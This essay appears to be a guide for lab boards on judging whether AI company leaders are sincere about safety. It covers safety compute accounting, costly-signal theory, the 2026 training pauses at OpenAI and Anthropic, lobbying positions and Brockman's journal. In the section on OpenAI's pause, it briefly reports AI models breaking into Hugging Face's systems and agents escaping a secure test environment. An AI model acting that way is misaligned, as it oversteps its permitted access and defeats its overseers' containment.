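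In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 were left after that year's resignations. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so part of his count covers the period after he left. He didn't count people who worked on the safety of current products, and he said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

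Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. A count of published safety papers would not show this, so an overseer should also ask how many papers managers held back.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would require measuring safety work as a share of the same kind of total at each lab, over the same weeks and with the same definition of safety work. The choice of total matters most for labs that belong to larger businesses. Alphabet's chips also run its search engine and cloud services, and Meta's run its social networks, so safety's share of all company compute would look tiny at both for reasons unrelated to their leaders' priorities. Safety's share of the compute used to develop general-purpose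 models would be a fairer measure.

### How the figures can mislead

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for labs to log, classify and publish their use of compute, and illustrate it with an imaginary company. The company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes its models more capable and 4% for other research. Another 4% runs classifiers, programs that check customers' requests for misuse, and most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the "other research" were safety work, the company could accurately report that safety gets 4% of its compute, about 6% of its research compute, or, counting the classifiers, 8% of its compute.

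A lab can easily count product work, such as the classifiers, as safety work. The classifiers prevent harm, but a lab also needs them to keep its customers and avoid bad publicity, so spending on them is weak evidence of a leader's priorities. A lab under pressure to spend more on safety could reclassify its whole content-moderation budget as safety spending and report a large increase without doing anything new.

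Work that serves both safety and commercial purposes is harder to classify. Goldman notes that some of the most effective methods for controlling today's chatbots, such as stopping them from writing malware, came from people working on AGI safety. Dean and Larsen would count any research that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Under this rule, it is hard to pass off product development as safety, but a lab gets no credit for useful safety work that also has commercial value. A board could ask for both a strict count and a generous one. If the strict count is 2% and the generous one is 15%, the directors know that the headline figure depends mostly on who classified the work.

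They can also check how projects are classified. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not classified as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A director could draw ten safety projects the same way and ask the researchers on each what result would have changed a release. Dean and Larsen warn that a lab could still abuse their basic method, for example by misclassifying its work or using chips outside the log. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error would hardly matter for confirming a large cut in capability research, which is their main purpose, but it would exceed a safety share of 4%.

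A safety budget also doesn't show what the leader gave up to provide it. In the economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab can take extra safety compute from its customers, which reduces their service but leaves the dates of new models unchanged, or from capability research, which slows the lab down. Gan's results don't support the view that only a leader who accepts the slowdown is serious. In one baseline case, taking safety compute from customers cut the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cut capability research. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they are a reason for a board to ask where the compute came from before judging the leader.

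The model also suggests that a lab loses little by promising safety a fixed share before it knows what the research will need, although that uncertainty is a common excuse for not doing so. This held for the fixed shares that Gan tested, except where safety work also advanced capabilities. OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research might be such an exception, since a system that can do that work could probably help with other AI research too.

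A safety team may have a large budget and hundreds of researchers but no power over a release, for example if a product manager sets the launch date before the team starts testing. Senator Chuck Grassley, in a letter to OpenAI, cited a July 2024 Washington Post report that the company's safety team had sped through tests meant to stop its GPT-4o model from causing catastrophic harm. If the team lacked time, twice as many chips might not have helped.

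A small safety budget does not prove that a leader is insincere. Several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, thought in 2024 that fears about AGI were overhyped. A leader who openly shares that view can consistently spend very little on the problem. The same budget is much harder to reconcile with telling legislators that AI could cause human extinction.

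### A quarterly table for the board

Nobody has established what share of a lab's compute should go to safety, so a board will learn more from tracking that share over time and comparing it with other teams' shares than from its level in any one quarter. The following table would fit on a page.

| What to request | What management reports | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute | A strict count and a generous one, with all chips converted to one unit | The last four quarters, and safety's share of total compute |
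| Requests for compute | Amounts requested, granted and refused, who refused them, and what the chips did instead | Refusal rates for capability and product teams |
| Chip quality | Share of safety's compute on the newest chips, and the usual wait for them | The same figures for capability teams |
| Headcount | People who spend most of their time on safety, and how many joined, left or moved | Growth in all research staff |
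| Pay | Median salary, bonus and shares at each level of seniority | Capability researchers at the same level |
| Other spending | Money for outside testing, grants and security | Budget at the start of the year |
| Testing time | For each release, the days testers had with the final version of the model | The days they asked for beforehand |
| Publication | Safety papers that staff submitted for approval, and how many managers approved, delayed or blocked | Other research papers |
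| Influence on releases | Each request from safety staff to delay or change a launch, and the outcome | The reasons management gave at the time |

The board should define what counts as safety work before it sees the first figures. If management later changes the definition, it should recalculate the earlier quarters to match, so that the board doesn't mistake the new definition for a change in priorities. Companies do the same when they change an accounting method.

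The table includes pay because pay affects the next year's headcount. If a safety researcher can double their income by moving to the team that trains the models, the safety team will gradually lose its best people, even if nobody cuts its budget.

Compiling the table should not take much work, because most of the figures already exist in payroll and in the systems that assign chips to jobs. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish their compute figures as often as every two weeks. Directors already see the company's unpublished accounts, so confidentiality is hardly a reason to keep the table from them, though it may be a reason not to publish all of it.

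Directors should expect some bad quarters. A lab that has just lost a data centre may turn down compute requests from every team, and safety's share may fall during a large training run and recover afterwards. A lasting pattern is more worrying, such as the lab refusing the safety team's requests twice as often as other teams' for a year, or testers asking for 20 days before each launch and always getting eight. Directors can then pick one of those refusals or launches and ask whoever made the decision to explain it.

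## Judging delays, pauses and other costly acts

When a lab holds back a model and says it did so for safety, the decision may reveal less about its leader's real priorities than it seems to. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses like this in 2026. A delay can be a smaller sacrifice than it appears, and a leader may gain more from announcing it than the company loses. Economists and political scientists have worked out when a sacrifice is good evidence about the person making it, and a board can apply their condition without much mathematics.

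### When an act separates sincere leaders from insincere ones

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out the idea using employers who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. In its main example, an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1. Each unit of schooling costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. An able worker gets the schooling because it costs 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't get it. Employers can then identify able workers by their schooling, even though it teaches nothing useful in this example. If employers required only 0.8 units, everyone would get that much schooling and employers couldn't use it to tell workers apart.

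For a lab leader, the condition is that being believed must be worth more than the act costs a sincere leader and less than it costs an insincere one:

cost to a sincere leader < value of being believed < cost to an insincere leader

The same delay can cost a sincere leader less than an insincere one because only the sincere leader values the extra safety. Suppose a delay loses $300 million in sales. If a sincere leader would have paid $200 million for the additional testing, the delay costs that leader a net $100 million. It costs an insincere leader the full $300 million.

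| Value of being believed | Sincere leader's net result from delaying | Insincere leader's net result from delaying | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$50 million | −$250 million | Neither |
| $200 million | +$100 million | −$100 million | Only the sincere leader |
| $400 million | +$300 million | +$100 million | Both |

A delay is strong evidence only when being believed is worth about $200 million. If the lab is about to sell shares or faces a vote in Congress, being believed may be worth $400 million, and then both sincere and insincere leaders would delay. If it is worth only $50 million, neither would, so an overseer shouldn't conclude that a leader who refuses to delay is insincere. A cheap delay is also poor evidence. If the chips for the next training run are late anyway, waiting for them might lose only $20 million in sales, and an insincere leader would readily call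 that a safety pause.

A leader gains no reputation from a delay that nobody hears about. So if a director finds an unannounced delay in the company's records, with no commercial reason for it, that is better evidence of the leader's priorities than any press release.

Leaders' circumstances also affect how much a delay costs them. A sincere leader whose company is running out of money may be unable to pay for a delay that an insincere leader with plenty of cash can afford.

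The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands with a public threat, which does it little harm unless it backs down and its own citizens punish it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The threat works because an audience can see a retreat and punish it, but a lab's audience often can't see when the lab backs down.

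### Four ways of paying for a signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this research to AI. It describes four mechanisms, which differ mainly in when the sender pays:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that will be costly to abandon. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training was one. When the company dropped it in 2026, critics objected, but the promise contained no penalty.
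- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities. The training time that OpenAI gave up in August 2026 is another, since the company cannot get it back.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models during training and testing uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work itself uses to run the models. OpenAI has to keep paying this, so an overseer can learn about its present priorities by checking whether it does.
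- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover some of them later. Anthropic's research on how its models work internally is expensive, but it could also help engineers fix faults that annoy customers.

CSET also compared how Anthropic and OpenAI released their first chatbots. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and its rivals hurried to respond. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when similar products were already available. CSET described the wait as a costly signal of restraint because Anthropic had risked losing future revenue. CSET also gave OpenAI credit for publishing a long account of GPT-4's risks, but thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed that account. Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, was on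 OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison led to a quarrel there.

The delay of Claude is fairly good evidence about the priorities of Anthropic's leaders in 2022. Few outsiders knew of it until March 2023, so it can't have done much for the company's reputation at the time. But ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic's leaders may have greatly underestimated what they were giving up. Anthropic was also a young company with few chips and hardly any sales staff, so it might have waited for ordinary business reasons.

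### A checklist for the pauses of 2026

An overseer can test a costly act against the separating condition with five questions:

1. Who pays? A leader who makes customers or junior staff bear the cost has given up little.
2. How much do they pay, compared with what the leader gains from being believed?
3. Could the company reverse the act quietly once attention moves elsewhere?
4. Would the company have needed to do it anyway, because of the law, an accident or a technical problem?
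5. Who outside management can confirm that it happened?

The table lists three acts from 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards it for succeeding at tasks. The details of OpenAI's pause come from Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The details of Anthropic's measures come from Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

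| | OpenAI's pause, August | Anthropic's delay, November | Anthropic's waiting period, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stopped | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days after training |
| What it continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Other research and development | The same research with older models |
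| Reason it gave | A July security incident, and tests suggesting "critical" hacking ability in a coming model | Better security for model weights and better alignment | A first step towards limiting how fast AI improves itself |
| What might follow | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold | A longer delay if progress by January is too slow | A longer wait in future |

#### OpenAI's two-week pause

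OpenAI paused training at an awkward time. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. But Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so the company probably lost few sales in the short term.

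This pause is weaker evidence of Altman's priorities because OpenAI needed it anyway. In July its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company's safety framework required stronger safeguards for a model with critical hacking ability. A leader who cared only about revenue would also want to prevent another break-in, which could bring lawsuits and new regulation. The pause still shows that Altman was willing to stop some work under pressure, which an overseer could not take for granted.

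Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. The security upgrades it had made after the July incident were insufficient. The company was willing to stop more than once, but it had also resumed at least some training before its fixes were good enough. A board would want to know who judged the fixes adequate in August and whether any safety staff disagreed.

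Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Liu described online commenters who asked what evidence outsiders could see that the new safeguards worked. Some wondered whether other labs would start citing safety when a training run had simply gone badly. A director could check for this by asking for the run's results from the days before the pause and the logs of what its chips did afterwards.

#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

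Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. That makes the delay better evidence than OpenAI's pause if Anthropic was otherwise ready to start, which is hard to check from outside. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That offers some protection, as does the legal risk a newly listed company takes if it misleads investors. The training schedule from before the decision would be more direct evidence, because a November start and reserved chips would show that Anthropic gave something up by waiting.

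How much Anthropic gave up is uncertain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had told investors that by the end of July its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks, but its existing models keep selling during the delay. If the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth, launching it six weeks late would lose roughly $750 million. The loss could be much larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed.

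*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. A 7% rise on the shares sold in that offering alone, valued at the offering price, is worth about $5.7 billion. If the delay caused the rise, its benefit to shareholders far exceeded that illustrative $750 million, and even an insincere leader would have had good reason to announce it. But weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have moved the price. Amodei also had to decide on the delay before he could see how investors would react, and many executives would have expected the shares to fall.

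Two other measures may prove better evidence than the delay. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, including several senior leaders. Managers could quietly move these people back, so a board should count them again in a year. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. If a model is already finished, the company has paid to train it and is giving up sales it could make now. Outsiders can easily check this pause because they would notice a launch.

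The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice each time, although Anthropic will repeat it with every new frontier model. If its staff normally spend two weeks testing a model before using it for research, they give up almost nothing by waiting. Outsiders can't see whether a researcher has used the model before the 14 days are up, but evaluators working inside the company might. Reuters noted that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry, and took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

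### Cost to the company and benefit to safety

A costly act can reveal a leader's priorities without making anyone safer. A chief executive who burned a billion dollars would prove they were willing to lose money but would protect nobody, much as the schooling in Spence's example taught students nothing. A cheap fix that stopped thieves from copying a model could prevent a disaster but reveal almost nothing about the leader who ordered it. An overseer should therefore judge what a leader gave up separately from what the act achieved.

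The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay.

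The group expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in the models from January 2027, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stressed that these figures are very uncertain.

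In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay can exceed a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn, but it stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock compared these figures with Amodei's own argument in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and concluded that the waiting periods would not provide that much time.

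These estimates measure only when capabilities arrive, but Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. If the company uses December to fix a security flaw that a foreign intelligence service could have used to steal a model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. In January, an overseer can ask which security and alignment work Anthropic finished, and whether it could have finished the same work with the training run already under way.

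The small effect on capabilities also matters when judging how much Anthropic gives up. If research continues almost as fast as before, Anthropic may lose much less than six weeks of its lead, even if a product reaches customers six weeks late.

Amodei's wider strategy makes his motives harder to judge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and other companies copy those practices to keep up. Amodei tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If this works, responsible practices help a company compete, so a leader with no interest in safety would adopt them too. That would be good for safety, but it would make those practices weaker evidence of any leader's priorities.

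Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but added that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. The board could ask for a dated list of these sacrifices, with the expected loss that management recorded at the time, and a list of the times Anthropic chose the revenue.

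### The regulatory capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public. Critics suspect that lab leaders who ask for regulation want rules that their established companies can afford and new competitors can't. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises Axios reporting. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) raised the same suspicion. People who favour regulation can share it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), published in the New Republic, argued that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

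Parts of the plan support the objection. Mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside each company could cost a small lab nearly as much as a large one, and a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford them. The proposed waiting period supports the objection less. It would restrict a lab most when its newest model was much better at AI research than its previous one, which is more likely at a leading company than at a newcomer.

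The main reply is that Amodei asked for less protection than a company seeking capture would want. Such a company would normally prefer one mild national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also acknowledged that Anthropic had been accused of capture for supporting regulation. But so far these are only written statements. Anthropic will have given up a real benefit to stand by them if Congress offers it a law that overrides the states and it opposes that law.

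A rule can also be worth having even if it helps its sponsor. Mandatory testing, for example, might both strengthen Anthropic's position and prevent a catastrophe. The capture objection is therefore a reason to examine a rule's details and the motives behind it, but it does not show that the rule is bad.

In September, Sacks also argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, as the conservative site Townhall reported in Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Companies usually answer by citing competition, which Anthropic also gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on LessWrong, used made-up odds to show why even a sincere leader might carry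 on. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the leader's lab builds the technology quickly and 60% when another lab does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

That calculation works only if the leader's own lab really is safer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström rejected the reasoning altogether, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He calculated that waiting 14 days for each of six model generations would gain only 84 days.

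Sacks's challenge is useful to an overseer even if the companies' answer is right, because a leader gives up more by slowing down alone than by asking for a law. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait but recommends at least 60 days, so competition would have to be the reason for a gap of at least 46 days. Its board could ask Amodei to put that explanation in writing as a conditional promise, for example that Anthropic will wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind verifiably do the same. If those companies agreed and Anthropic still waited only 14 days, it could no longer use competition with them to justify the shorter wait.

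## Comparing public statements with private records and lobbying

A leader who calls for AI regulation in a speech gives up nothing until a legislature writes a bill. Then the company's lobbyists have to tell lawmakers which clauses they want removed, and its executives may spend money for or against the politicians who wrote those clauses. An overseer can compare the speech with records of the lobbying and spending.

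Senators like to hear that a company welcomes oversight, while investors like to hear that nothing will slow it down. A leader who is speaking strategically benefits from telling each group what it wants to hear, as long as neither learns what the other was told. Contradictions are more likely from such a leader than from a sincere one, who tells both groups roughly the same thing. They are most informative when the leader didn't expect one audience to find out what the other had heard.

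Private statements aren't always more honest than public ones, because people flatter investors, boast to friends and use diaries to try out ideas they drop by the next morning.

### Matching the question and the date

A reviewer can start with a narrow question, such as whether a state should be able to fine an AI company for failing to publish a safety report, and collect what the company's leaders said about it within a few months. Over a longer period, a change of mind can look like deception. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He made both statements in public, two years apart, so they are evidence that his position changed, whatever the reason, and not that he was telling two audiences different things.

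Each kind of record also leaves something out. US lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not which side it took. Letters about a bill state a position, though a company can leave the harshest wording to its trade association. Internal messages can reveal the most, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit. Directors can ask for them, along with the instructions the company gave its lobbyists.

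### Greg Brockman's journal

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its promise to remain a nonprofit. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, so outsiders can now compare what OpenAI's leaders told Musk with what Brockman wrote at the time.

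In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. The table shows what followed, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Brockman used "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a public mission.

| Date | What the founders told Musk or his aide | What Brockman wrote privately |
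|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Altman: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman: he would "like to continue" with it | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" |
| November 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever presented ways to raise more charitable money | "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"; "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"; "it would be nice to be making the billions" |
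| January 2018 | Brockman: OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit" | |

Brockman also wrote that Musk could "correctly" say the others had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Musk kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

OpenAI had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's claims without a trial. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way that most favours the other side, and decide only whether there is a real dispute for a jury. Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about the nonprofit, and Brockman's notes dealt with the same subject, so Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive. She did not find that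 he had deceived anyone. Her summary of the "lie" passage left out its condition, that OpenAI would become a b-corp three months later, though she had quoted the full passage earlier in the ruling.

Musk's lawyer told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026).

### What the longer extracts change

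OpenAI published more of the notes the next day in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Right after the line about a lie, Brockman had drafted what to tell Musk instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to "see the fundraising landscape". In context, he seems to be working out how to avoid a false promise. OpenAI also says that "commit" referred to specific terms from Musk, including two more board seats and an agreement not to quit for some time, and that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted them.

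The longer notes also change the meaning of a quotation from Musk. His lawyers wrote that he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of that call, he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp", both of which are for-profit companies. He did want the nonprofit to continue in some form.

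However, OpenAI chose these extracts to defend itself, and one of them has a gap in the middle. OpenAI concedes that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit, but says they had told Musk this. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's comment that Musk could correctly call them dishonest about it. OpenAI's post also doesn't address the lines about $1 billion and "making the billions". Brockman testified in May that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Wanting to be rich doesn't rule out caring about a mission, but a board would want to know about Brockman's financial motive before taking his advice on restructuring.

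The journal is good evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017, and OpenAI hardly disputes it. It is much weaker evidence that he deceived Musk, because that depends on what he told Musk. His promise in January 2018 that OpenAI would "try" to stay a nonprofit is qualified, as we would expect if he was avoiding a lie. Altman's cheerful email in September wasn't strictly a commitment, but Musk had just demanded one and could easily have taken it that way. None of these passages is about whether OpenAI would delay a dangerous model.

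No jury chose between the two readings. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*), leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. After three weeks of testimony, some of it about Altman's dismissal in 2023, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors answered only the questions about timing, and Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). Neither the verdict nor the January ruling therefore establishes whether Brockman did anything wrong.

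A director who receives a damaging extract should ask for the whole entry and for everything on the same subject from the surrounding weeks. Someone neither side chose should do the search. Before reading further, the director should also write down what each interpretation predicts. If Brockman was planning to deceive Musk, later messages should contain the firm commitment he had told himself he couldn't give.

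### Musk's own safety claims

Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit, which makes it unsafe by the standard he set in court. He avoided elaborating because SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was in a legally restricted period before selling shares.

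OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever somebody else was in control. There is some support for this in the court record, which shows that Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI says he also demanded full control and majority ownership in 2017 and talked about his children controlling AGI, but OpenAI is his opponent in the case.

Musk could want control of AI and still be sincere about its dangers, since a person who truly feared AI and trusted nobody else with it would want control too. His conduct at xAI, which he has run since 2023, is more useful evidence. The company published its revised safety framework months late and released Grok 4 without a model card. Axios also noted Grok's tendency to post racist messages, create sexual images of adults without their consent and generate explicit images of children. Any lab can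 have a bad failure, but this combination is more likely under a leader who puts other things ahead of safety.

The evidence on Musk's political positions is mixed. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. A pause would have helped a new company catch up. In 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill would have bound xAI as well as its rivals, so his support for it counts in his favour.

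### Four companies and four sets of rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records companies' positions and is a good starting point for this comparison. The table covers four disputes. Preemption means a federal law that overrides state laws.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Lobbied against them; later signed the EU's code of practice | Not among the companies reported to have lobbied against them; signed the code | Lobbied against them; later signed the code | Lobbied against them; refused to sign the code |
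| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Asked the governor to accept compliance with other rules instead | Endorsed | Publicly neutral | Called it a step in the right direction after it had passed the legislature |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Supported | Opposed | Supported, with a light federal framework | Supported |

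OpenAI's work on the EU AI Act shows why dates matter when comparing public and private positions. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate to require licenses for some AI models. OpenAI replied that officials had requested its views and that the draft law had changed a lot since then. The two positions can be consistent, because GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman wanted licensed, but few people who heard his testimony would have guessed what OpenAI had asked of EU officials.

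Companies can also leave it to their trade associations to oppose a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after several groups urged him to, including NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Their letter called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. A board should therefore ask what the company's trade associations said, as well as what the company said.

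The dispute over SB 53, a law on safety transparency, offers the cleanest comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic started from nearly the same premise. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules" and asked for national standards. A month later, Anthropic (2025) also preferred federal rules to a "patchwork", but endorsed the bill because AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI could therefore have preferred federal law without resisting SB 53. Most other companies' executives stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty.

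OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made the company's request to the governor in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). According to PYMNTS, he argued that the EU's code, which OpenAI planned to sign, already contained requirements similar to many California was considering. If so, SB 53 would have added only a modest burden, although complying with dozens of slightly different state laws would add much more.

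OpenAI has since changed its position. In 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew its support, endorsed a much stronger bill and suggested SB 53 as a possible model for federal law, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The company may have sincerely changed its mind or just given way to staff. Internal memos from before the switch could help a director tell which.

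### Favouring regulation and opposing a bill

The innocent explanation for many of these gaps is that a leader who wants regulation can still think a particular bill is bad, for example because it duplicates other rules or creates paperwork without reducing risk. Anthropic also asked California to change SB 1047 by dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting enforcement before any harm had happened. Critics saw these changes as weakening the bill.

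To test this explanation, an overseer can ask the company before the vote what wording it would support, then watch what it does if lawmakers adopt that wording. Anthropic did reasonably well by this test on SB 1047. It became more favourable after lawmakers made many of the changes it had requested, though it never fully endorsed the bill. A company that finds a new objection after every amendment probably doesn't want the law at all.

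Directors can also test the claim "We would prefer a federal law." The company can publish the law it wants, and directors can compare what it spent promoting that law with what it spent fighting the state bill. They can also check when the company wants federal preemption of state laws to begin. A company that only wants one consistent set of rules can support preemption once a federal standard is in place, since preempting state laws earlier would leave a period with hardly any rules.

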